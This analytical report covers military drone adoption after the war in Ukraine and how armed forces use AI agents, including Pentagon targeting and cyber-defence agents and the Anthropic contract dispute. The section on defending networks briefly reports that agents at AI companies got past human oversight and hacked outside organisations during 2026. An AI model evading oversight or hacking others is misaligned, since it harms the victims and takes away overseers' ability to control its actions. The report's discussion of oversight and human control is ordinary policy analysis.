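Here *A* attackers each send *a* accurate missiles, *B* defenders each stop *d* of them, and it takes *s* hits to disable one defender. Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed *B*.

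In a hypothetical example, ten trucks each carry a gunner who can stop one drone, and two hits disable a truck. If 20 drones attack, they disable (20 − 10) ÷ 2 = 5 trucks. If 40 attack, the formula gives 15, so all ten trucks are disabled. In a second case, the trucks are split into two groups of five, and the enemy finds only one group.

| Accurate drones | Trucks lost if together | Trucks lost if split |
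|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 10 | 5 |

When drones are few, trucks that stay together protect one another. Scattering helps only when drones are plentiful and the enemy cannot find every truck. Armour also reduces losses. If each vehicle could take 12 hits, 40 drones would disable only two or three of the ten.

Davis concludes that troops should scatter while the enemy can see and strike them, mass briefly to take a position after suppressing the enemy's drones, and then scatter again. The better Ukrainian units attack in much this way. But he attributes more to the salvo equations than they support. In the basic formula, defenders pool their protection, which favours staying together, and there is no term for being seen. The case for scattering comes from adding the chance of going unnoticed.

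The formula also assumes that the drones arrive at once. As many as a dozen teams in Jajcay's sector competed for a handful of frequencies, and his team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. One Ukrainian soldier told Reuters that he had seen 54 drones attack a single target within an hour, but that is only about one a minute, which gives gunners time to reload. The model therefore suits long-range raids on air defences better than it suits most FPV attacks. Such models are useful for seeing which numbers matter, but Hughes himself thought they could not predict a battle in advance, because nobody knows the right numbers to put in.

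### What depends on conditions in Ukraine

FPV drones do best along a front that hardly moves. RUSI found that pilots have to stay still while flying and that most FPV kills happen within three kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions. Reconnaissance drone teams can have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment, so they cannot move quickly. An army that advanced 20 kilometres in a day would overrun some of the enemy's teams and leave its own behind.

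Mines, trenches and artillery had already stopped most movement at the front by early 2023, when FPV drones were still fairly rare. Drones have helped keep the front static, mainly by making it harder to start moving again.

Ukraine's reliance on drones is also partly due to shortages. Senior officers in its drone regiments told RUSI that they use FPV drones very inefficiently because they lack other weapons. An army with plenty of shells, guided bombs and infantry would not need drones to cause 80% of enemy casualties, so treating that figure as a target would be a mistake. RUSI similarly warns NATO against simply copying Ukrainian units. Those units were holding a long front with depleted forces in 2025, while NATO is preparing its first-line troops for a possible war in 2028.

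Jajcay goes further and advises NATO armies not to buy FPV drones. He would give troops more mortars, plus a smaller number of better loitering munitions for difficult targets. His numbers come from one team in one sector, before fibre-optic and self-steering drones were common. The team mostly attacked targets others had already hit, so its results are a poor test of what FPV drones can do. But his advice about mortars is sound for any army that can keep them supplied.

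Of the changes drones have brought, the danger to massed troops depends least on conditions in Ukraine. Any enemy with a few thousand cheap drones and a way to find targets could attack an assembly area or a supply road, even without Ukraine's experience. Air superiority would probably reduce the number of attacks, though nobody knows by how much. Planners were therefore right to keep their howitzers and tanks, but wrong to have so few small drones and so little protection against enemy drones.

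## What other armed forces have done with the lessons of Ukraine

Since 2023 the Pentagon has started a new drone effort roughly every year, usually before the previous one had met its target. By December 2026 it had changed its orders, its organisation and the way it picks drones, but deliveries were late, and training and doctrine had barely begun to change. European forces are at a similar stage but have less money. An exercise in Estonia in 2025 and Iran's drone attacks in 2026 showed that some units were still poorly protected after years of watching the war in Ukraine.

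### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator programme in August 2023. She wanted to field thousands of air, land and sea machines by August 2025 that were "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. Hicks had China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops in mind, though officials said they had also drawn on Ukraine's experience. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes for the first year and secured another $200 million, then requested $500 million for the second.

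The Pentagon had delivered hundreds of machines by the deadline, according to several current and former officials who spoke to DefenseScoop (2025). Officials familiar with the programme told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract. Two years is still fast compared with the nine years the Army's platoon quadcopter took. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had told Congress in October 2023 that the purchasing system could meet such a timetable only outside its normal budget rules.

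The choice of machines probably slowed Replicator too. Its purchases included the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, and the Dive-LD, an underwater drone. These are far more complicated than a quadcopter with a warhead, and no consumer industry makes their parts by the million.

It is hard to say whether the hundreds of systems that arrived were the right ones. Some members of Congress complained that they could not get basic information about the programme. The Pentagon's inspector general examined whether the first systems suited American forces in the Pacific, but its report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), is classified and has no public version. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by November 2025 the Pentagon had moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations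 Command.

### Drone Dominance

In a memo of 10 July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth conceded that American units lacked the small, lethal drones that a modern battlefield requires. He ordered that every squad have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026, starting with combat units in the Indo-Pacific. He also cancelled guidance from 2021 and 2022 on how the services bought and used drones.

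The $1 billion Drone Dominance Program is the largest purchasing effort to come out of these lessons. Companies compete for orders in four contests called Gauntlets. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the original plan, which was to buy 30,000 drones from 12 companies at $5,000 each in the first round. By the end, five companies would supply 150,000 at $2,300 each, bringing the total over two years to about 340,000.

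The plan has since shrunk from 340,000 drones. West (2026) told the Senate that the goal was over 200,000 by January 2028. A billion dollars would buy 340,000 drones at about $2,900 each, or 200,000 at $5,000, so officials may have been leaving room for higher prices. By June 2026, officials at the Department of War (now a second title for the Defense Department) were giving a final target price of about $3,000.

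The contests change how the Pentagon chooses drones. At Fort Benning in Georgia in February and March 2026, soldiers flew drones from some two dozen companies through mock missions and scored each one partly on ease of use. Officials said they were not buying on "paper requirements". A London company, Skycutter, came first with 99.3 points, about 12 ahead of the runner-up, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026). A firm selling Ukrainian designs also won an order. This was eight months after Hegseth's memo, when officers following the ordinary process might still have been writing the specification.

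Deliveries were slower. The winners were meant to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. In June, Pentagon officials said they had ordered 30,000, but the programme's tracking site showed 20,000, of which the military had accepted 1,040, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). By 25 August, companies had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, or 60%, though many of those were still waiting for inspection. Only three of the eleven companies had delivered their full order.

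Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) attributes the slow deliveries to a shortage of the non-Chinese motors, batteries, chips and sensors that American law requires. The organisers expected the shortage and hoped that large orders would attract new suppliers. The Pentagon has also lent $800 million to an Alabama company, Performance Drone Works, to mass-produce components. The loan equals most of what the Pentagon plans to spend on the drones themselves, which suggests that little of this industry existed in the United States.

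Prices have been more encouraging. The Marine Corps paid $17 million for about 8,000 FPV drones, or roughly $2,125 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. That is about six times the cheapest Ukrainian price but about a tenth of what the Army paid for each of its scouting quadcopters, which are more elaborate and built to be reused.

The second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson in Colorado, ended in September 2026. Soldiers flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies, and the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. In the first contest, only 24% of drones flew 10 kilometres. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that in the second, all 11 models that soldiers tested at long range reached 15 kilometres. The improvement is only partly real, because companies had to pass a qualifying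 event first and the second contest had a separate category for long-range models. According to DroneXL, the organisers had also promised jamming and loss of satellite navigation for this round. Skydio's drones had failed under those conditions in Ukraine, so it would be more useful to know how many of the 23 models coped with them than how far the models flew.

If the second batch takes as long as the first, most of it will arrive after the deadline for equipping every squad. Ukraine used a little over 200,000 drones a month in 2025, and at that rate all the drones the programme aims to supply would last about four weeks. A stock of that size is defensible for a country at peace, since a larger one would soon be out of date. But it depends on factories being able to expand production quickly in an emergency, and the parts shortage suggests that they can't yet.

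### A command for autonomous warfare

In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would sit beneath an existing command. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Any organisation would struggle to absorb a more than two hundredfold budget increase in a year, though much of the money would presumably go on contracts rather than staff.

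By 30 September the plan had grown into a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over money and people that the Army or Navy has. Hegseth said that Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt, and that no single type of drone wins wars. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that, as an interim step, Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, a team that will spend a year working out how to bring operators and engineers together and move spending decisions closer to front-line units. He named it after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated French knights. Owen West, who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*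 that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

West and Strasiser set out the next steps in a memo of 30 November 2026, which Vincent obtained:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Direct the services on career fields for robotics | 4 December 2026 |
| Consult Congress on the command's powers | 31 December 2026 |
| Nominate a commander | 7 January 2027 |
| Initial operational capability | 1 October 2027 |

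Directing the services to create a career field may matter most in the long run if Rosen is right that armed forces change when officers can build careers on a new way of fighting. That direction can be given quickly, but it will be years before anyone knows whether the field's members get promoted.

The command depends heavily on Congress, although West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation did not come. In mid-October Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Until the money arrives, the command consists mostly of a plan and a small staff.

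### Training, doctrine and the Army's drone battalion

Hegseth's July 2025 orders also covered training. He wanted units to fight mock "drone wars" against each other in 2026, and every major training event to include drones by 2027, DefenseScoop reported. A unit can meet the 2027 goal by flying one quadcopter over an otherwise unchanged exercise.

The Army has meanwhile ended one of its more serious experiments, in which an airborne infantry battalion took on a specialised drone mission based on Ukrainian experience. The battalion was due to return to ordinary airborne infantry work in September 2026, after an exercise in Germany. Three senators and a congressman, from both parties, wrote to the Army with "deep concerns", according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership* (2026). *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones* (Sampson, 2026)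 reports the Army's reply that drones belong at every level of its formations and that it did not want them concentrated in one unit.

Russian brigades suffered when they lost their own drone crews, which supports the Army's argument. But Ukraine has specialist units as well as drone companies in its brigades, and the specialists develop methods and teach them to everyone else. An army that is only starting to write its drone doctrine needs a place to develop it, and it is strange to give up a battalion that has spent months doing that work. Less than two weeks after the Army defended the decision, Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare.

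The Army is also creating a new specialism, the robotics technician. The training chief of its Special Forces argues that drone pilots and mechanics will not be enough and that the technicians' real work will be constant adaptation (Tucker, 2026, *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*). Ukrainian engineers do similar work near the front. It is hard to teach from a fixed syllabus, because what instructors know about frequencies and software will be out of date by the time a class graduates.

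The Navy intends to move away from tight groups of large ships towards a mixed fleet with many uncrewed vessels. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that leadership and organisation were holding it back. Leaders changed often, and priorities changed with them. The Maritime Executive reports that the Navy had itself concluded more than a decade earlier that it needed to reorganise how it bought autonomous systems, and that its uncrewed programmes tended to be neglected in offices that put crewed ships and aircraft first. The Navy accepted GAO's findings and has begun to make changes, but it had already known about the problem for more than ten years, so another headquarters and another strategy will not necessarily help.

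### The exercise in Estonia

In May 2025 Estonia held an exercise called Hedgehog with more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. Ukrainian drone operators, some of them straight from the front, joined the side playing the enemy. The Wall Street Journal reported the following February that a battle group of several thousand, including British and Estonian troops, tried to attack. About ten Ukrainians counterattacked, and in roughly half a day they "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other mock strikes. The Estonian officer who organised the opposing drones said his side had put two battalions out of action in a day.

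Those scores are probably too high. Most FPV attacks in Ukraine fail, but exercises usually count a mock strike as a success. A peacetime exercise in a NATO country also can't reproduce the jamming along the front, because such jamming would disrupt civilian phones and aircraft.

The troops' behaviour before they were hit is better evidence. One participant on the opposing side recalled that they had walked about in the open and parked their vehicles and tents without disguise. NATO armies had by then been able to watch drone footage from Ukraine for three years. Hiding from drones needs no new equipment or budget, but commanders do need to practise it until it becomes a habit. The Defense Science Board had recommended this kind of exercise in 2016, and it found a weakness without killing anyone. A single exercise cannot show whether the units have since changed, and the best way to find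 out would be to run it again with the same Ukrainians.

### Iran's drones in 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired missiles and large numbers of long-range drones at American bases and the countries that host them, including Gulf states. Many of the drones were Shaheds, the type that Russia had been launching at Ukraine since 2022.

Defenders shot down most of the Iranian drones. By 3 March the defence ministry of the United Arab Emirates had counted 812 and reported intercepting 755, or 93%. The other 57 fell inside the country. These are a wartime government's own figures, but they suggest that its defences worked fairly well. In Kuwait, however, a drone got through on 1 March, hit an American command post at the port of Shuaiba and killed six soldiers.

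A high interception rate can also be expensive. A Patriot missile costs millions of dollars and a Shahed tens of thousands, so an enemy can gain from an attack even if it loses nearly every drone, especially if the missiles take years to replace. Fighters armed with cheap guided rockets cost less to use, but they have to be in the air at the right moment. Ukraine had been working on this problem for years and was already mass-producing interceptor drones.

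American officials knew about the danger. In September 2024 they launched a second phase of Replicator to defend against small drones, but they announced its first purchase only on 11 January 2026, seven weeks before the war. Interceptor drones tested in Ukraine reached the region in large numbers only after the attacks had begun, and Ukraine sent its own specialists to help. In 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force gave Perennial Autonomy, a company associated with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, a contract worth up to $500 million for interceptors and attack drones.

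The United States was quicker to copy the Shahed attack drone than to prepare to defend against it. It showed its cheap version, called LUCAS, at the Pentagon in July 2025 and used it in the first days of the war with Iran. One reason may be that a military can buy one design from one supplier and give it to one unit, but has to defend every base, port and fuel depot within range.

### Britain, NATO and the argument over housewives

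Britain's Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, based much of its plan for the British Army on the war in Ukraine. It proposed that crewed vehicles provide only 20% of the Army's fighting power, with 40% coming from reusable drones and 40% from single-use weapons such as shells, missiles and attack drones. It also recommended creating a centre for uncrewed systems and spending a tenth of the equipment budget on new technology. The government accepted all 62 recommendations, but the investment plan that was supposed to pay for them, due in autumn 2025, was delayed into 2026.

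NATO has set up a start-up accelerator called DIANA, a €1 billion investment fund backed by 24 of its members, and a centre in Poland where its staff study the war with Ukrainians. These bodies can find a promising company or pass on a lesson, but national ministries buy the weapons and national armies train the troops. Herzog and Kunertova (2024) interviewed senior officials in Brussels for *NATO and Emerging Technologies* and concluded that NATO could become a leading forum for military technology only if it overhauled many of its bureaucratic habits. They also note that the United States spends several times as much on emerging technology as all of Europe.

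NATO's traditional strength is setting common standards, so that one country's shells fit another's guns. Herzog and Kunertova think this has helped members adopt new equipment. Common standards are harder to apply to a drone whose radio changes every few weeks. Standards for batteries, connectors and data might still work, and would spare NATO armies some of the trouble Ukraine has had with its hundreds of incompatible models.

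Part of European industry is unconvinced. Armin Papperger, chief executive of the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, told The Atlantic in March 2026 that he saw no real innovation in Ukrainian drone-making. He compared it to playing with Lego and described housewives printing parts in their kitchens. President Zelensky replied that if every Ukrainian housewife could make drones, every one of them could run Rheinmetall. The company then issued a statement praising Ukraine's efforts.

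Papperger was right that the parts are ordinary, but he was judging the drones by the standards of a company that makes tanks, much like the established disk-drive firms in Christensen's study. Much of the novelty is in how fast the designers respond to the front, which is not visible in the product. His company, Rheinmetall, also sells anti-aircraft guns that are among the better defences against cheap drones, so its orders are evidence that the drones matter.

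### Preparing for the wrong war

Some critics have the opposite worry, that forces will copy Ukraine too closely, even though its methods suit a static front and an army short of other weapons. RUSI gave NATO armies this warning, and it applies more strongly in the Pacific. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and soldiers at Fort Carson tested the "deep strike" drones at a range of 15 kilometres. Troops already on Taiwan or a small island could use such a drone against a landing, but it could not reach a Chinese port or an airfield on the mainland. Hegseth nevertheless told the services to equip Indo-Pacific combat units first.

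The Congressional Research Service raised the same doubt about Replicator's longer-range systems and also questioned whether they could cope with the region's weather. Some observers fear that Replicator will take funds from long-range anti-ship missiles, which the United States would certainly need in a war over Taiwan.

This is a good argument against treating the FPV drone as the main lesson of the war, and Hegseth himself said that no single type of drone was the main lesson. It is a much weaker argument for waiting. The war with Iran had no trenches or static front, but cheap drones still crossed the Gulf and killed soldiers in a port. Estonia's most likely enemy is the Russian army, so it has good reason to copy much of what Ukraine does, including its use of FPV drones. The United States has more reason to buy longer-range drones and protect its bases. Both countries need troops who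 hide from drones without being told.

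## Where armed forces use AI agents today

The Pentagon has adopted AI agents much faster than it adopted cheap drones, but mostly for office work. Roughly half a million of its people use generative AI nearly every day. Agents that defend computer networks are still being tested, though some already run on the Army's live network. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced agents that suggest targets to commanders, but it has published little about who uses them.

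Officials and reporters use the word "agent" loosely. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* gives a scheduled search as an example of an agent's work. Pentagon staff have built hundreds of thousands of agents, but many probably follow saved instructions rather than plan a series of actions to reach a goal.

| Use | What the software does | What a person decides | Stage in late 2026 |
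|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Drafts documents, fills in forms, repeats set tasks | Whether to use the result | Routine |
| Writing software | Writes and changes code | Whether to accept changes that affect security or safety | Allowed under rules in force since September |
| Classifying information | Helps to sort what is secret | Not yet clear | Pilot announced |
| Defending Army networks | Does the work of analysts and data engineers | Whether the work is right, and how much access to allow | Trial, partly on the live network |
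| Finding targets | Scans intelligence and offers options | Which option to take, if any | Announced, extent of use unknown |

### Office work

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil portal, which gave more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to Google's Gemini models. It added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Staff use them for planning, policy and logistics paperwork, and for chores such as travel forms. Officials have also boasted of using the portal to write reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

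In early 2025 about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By 22 September 2026, 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to another senior official. The portal can't have had more users in one week than in its whole existence, so either one figure was out of date or the officials were counting differently. Mazol's estimate of half a million near-daily users, about one in six of the people with access, is more informative than either total, because the totals include anyone who logged in once to look around.

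Staff can also build their own agents on the portal. They made more than 40,000 in the first week, when the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, had expected a handful, according to *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google, which supplies the tool. By the page's count, they have made more than half a million since. That figure covers all the agents people have set up, whether or not anyone still uses them.

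A special task force is now helping units such as the 82nd Airborne Division change their routines around the portal, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). Changes in routine are better evidence of absorption than login counts. Mazol said the Pentagon would also put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks. The limit may be computing power. Stanley told the same conference he was scared that people were putting AI into everything, because neither the Pentagon nor industry had the capacity to run it all. He wants staff to use smaller models where those are good enough.

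### Code and secrets

The Pentagon's rules for AI-assisted software took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and test it as they would human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for security or safety. Developers must also record which models they used, may not paste non-public code into outside tools that the department has not approved, and remain fully accountable for the result.

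These rules are sensible, but they depend on reviewers having enough time. An agent can write code much faster than a person can check it, so a team that uses agents to produce five times as much code will need many more hours of review, or its reviewers will skim.

*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence and Vincent, 2026) reports that on 5 October Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered a small trial of an Air Force system called ACME to begin within six months. The hundreds of officials who can decide what information is secret work with old software, make many mistakes and classify too much. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper.

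If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. That could mean that ACME makes the decisions or only stores them. Feinberg described it as a set of "artificial intelligence-aided tools", so it may not be an agent.

Josh Wallin, an AI researcher at the think tank CNAS, told the reporters that automation could reduce over-classification and help allies share information. But he warned that software could make mistakes faster, and that an enemy might piece together a secret from many documents that are harmless on their own. The second danger is hard to test for in a short trial, because each decision could look correct.

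### Defending networks

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for jobs in its network teams. A colonel leads the task force, which began with nearly a dozen people. Its first agents did the work of data engineers and exploitation analysts. By October the task force had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). These teams normally consist of specialists who look for intruders and close the gaps that let them in.

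The agents gain access in stages. They first practise in a sandbox, a closed copy where mistakes do no harm. Human operators check their work, retrain them and move on to the next task with them. The task force has since let agents work inside the Army's part of the military network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said it treats each agent like a human operator with basic skills and loosens the limits as the agent improves.

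Eubank also said that none of the agents had yet strayed. That is encouraging, but it is a commander's account of a six-month-old project whose agents have narrow jobs. During 2026, agents at leading AI companies got past human oversight and hacked outside organisations, so the Army has good reason to go slowly. Its plan to reduce the guardrails over time will test the agents harder than the sandbox does.

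The Army is also buying agents from industry. More than 100 companies applied to its Project Griffin, which is meant to provide a full set of agents for defending networks. The Army narrowed the field to ten and then two, and planned to announce the winners in mid-October. Army officials argue that attackers already use AI and that human defenders alone will respond too slowly. The case for agents is stronger here than in office work, because an intruder may need only minutes to do damage.

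### Offering targets to commanders

The Pentagon announced its targeting tool, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems, pick out important developments and present a commander with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, for Europe, and for Central and South America. MeriTalk reports that the agents will also support operational planning and "predictive targeting".

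Palantir, one of the contractors, also supplies the Maven Smart System, which already does much of the military's targeting analysis. Harper reports that more than 100,000 people used Maven by September, so AI-assisted targeting is routine, even if agents are not yet part of it everywhere. According to the June announcement, Agent Network will be tested throughout its development and fielding, so the project seems to be at an early stage.

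Officials insist that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. That is true of the final step. But if the agents reduce a thousand reports to three options, they have done part of the selecting in the ordinary sense of the word, much like the agent that searches for a hostage in Davidovic's example. The commander can examine all three options but has no practical way to check what the agents left out.

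Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep humans in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Speed makes this worse because an option that arrives in seconds is only an advantage if the commander acts on it quickly, and a careful check could use up most of the time saved.

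In July 2025, Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argued on mathematical grounds that a language model is bound to make something up when a task needs more computing steps than the model can take. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes, and a machine can solve problems with more steps that it cannot solve with fewer, according to a standard theorem in computer science. Defense One applies Sikka's argument to the new tool.

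The theorem is sound but has little bearing on targeting. An agent that needs more steps can write more tokens or pass a long calculation to an ordinary program. The more likely errors are misreading a blurred image or relying on an old record of a building's use, and neither depends much on the number of steps.

Many Pentagon offices are starting to use agents. A defence intelligence official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that tracking how each agent performs was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. This worry applies most to the agents that staff build for themselves. A single targeting programme with a known owner should be easier to monitor, though a mistake there would do far more damage.

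The line between office tools and targeting also depends partly on rules for users. When GenAI.mil opened, staff reportedly received a list of dos and don'ts that barred them from using it for targeting decisions "without human validation". Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* reports this second-hand from an anonymous source. If it is right, staff may use the tool for targeting decisions as long as somebody checks the answer. That matters little while the portal handles only unclassified data, but will matter more once the models are on secret networks.

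American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the air campaign against Iran. That number is poor evidence of how much AI, let alone AI agents, contributed, because planners prepare target lists long before a war. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that misunderstandings about AI's part in the strikes have obscured a deeper issue, which is how quickly armed forces are giving up deliberation for speed.

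### The strategy and the office behind it

Hegseth set out the policy behind this push in an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026. Agent Network is the second of its seven "pace-setting projects". In a subsection on replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A supplier that signs it cannot forbid anything the law allows. The remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policies, which its leaders can change.

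Stanley has rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament", according to Graham. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and by mid-November Stanley's office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, had become the Super Intelligence Office, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The order defines the new term to cover exactly the same technology as the old one. Stanley still runs the office and its projects continue, so the new name is not evidence of what its systems can do.

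### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused the "any lawful use" clause. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. When the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these facts as undisputed.

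Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use a law on emergency production to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March.

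Hegseth's main argument was that no supplier should have a veto over the military. The principle is reasonable, since an army does not ask a shell manufacturer where it may fire. But Anthropic's restrictions gave it much less than a veto. They were only a contract term, which the company had no technical means of enforcing. It also could not directly see how the military used Claude, so it might not have learned of a breach. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

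Two courts have since ruled in opposite directions, on separate orders under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that the label did not meet the terms of the law Hegseth had used. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, replacing Claude with Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok did not make the Pentagon's systems safer.

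The second order rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Earlier in the case, the court had written that it would not lightly override such judgements during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

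On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. His prediction is based on only three major cases since 2018.

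For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. In August, a court ruled against the wider ban, which covered all federal agencies and any business between Anthropic and defence contractors. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### Other armed forces

Outsiders know much less about other countries, and most of what they know concerns chatbots and image recognition, not agents. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's freely available Llama model into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. In 2025, Chinese military units published tenders naming models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is good evidence of interest and research but weak evidence of routine use,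 because a tender only describes what a unit hopes to buy.

There is hardly any reliable public evidence that Russia uses AI agents in headquarters or cyber units. The military AI it is publicly known to use is mostly on drones. The scarcity of evidence could be due to secrecy as easily as to a lack of agents.

Ukraine routinely uses software to pick out vehicles in drone video for its Delta system, but people still choose the targets. Recognising a tank in an image is a single step, so this software is not an agent in the stricter sense, though an agent could use it as a tool.

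The British Army trialled a targeting network called ASGARD in May 2025, at the Hedgehog exercise in Estonia. ASGARD links sensors, AI decision-support software and weapons, and the defence ministry said ASGARD cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. Officials described software that advises people, not agents that pursue a goal by themselves. France is at an earlier stage. Military AI reported in November 2026 that the country was planning an international military AI centre.

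## What the drone record predicts about the adoption of AI agents

Armed forces will probably give most of their staff access to AI agents years before they reorganise their fighting units around the agents. Several theories that help explain why armed forces neglected cheap drones support this forecast, and the Pentagon's first year with its GenAI.mil portal is consistent with those theories. But agents are so different from drones that some lessons from Ukraine do not apply to them, and a few would lead to wrong predictions.

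### How far the comparison holds

| Feature | Small drones | AI agents | The drone lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per copy | Hundreds of dollars, usually lost in the attack | Almost nothing to copy, but each task uses paid computing | Carries over: count the cost per success |
| Factories | Output depends on motors, batteries and assembly | No assembly, but a lot of computing power | Mostly lapses |
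| Control of updates | Pilots and workshops near the front | Mainly the supplier | Reverses |
| Visibility of failure | The drone crashes or misses on camera | A wrong answer can look right | Reverses |
| Speed of feedback | Minutes | Minutes for code, perhaps years for a war plan | Carries over only for some jobs |
| Range of uses | Scouting, attack, mining, supply | Most work done at a desk | Lapses |
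| Suppliers | Both armies rely on Chinese parts | A few AI companies | Carries over |

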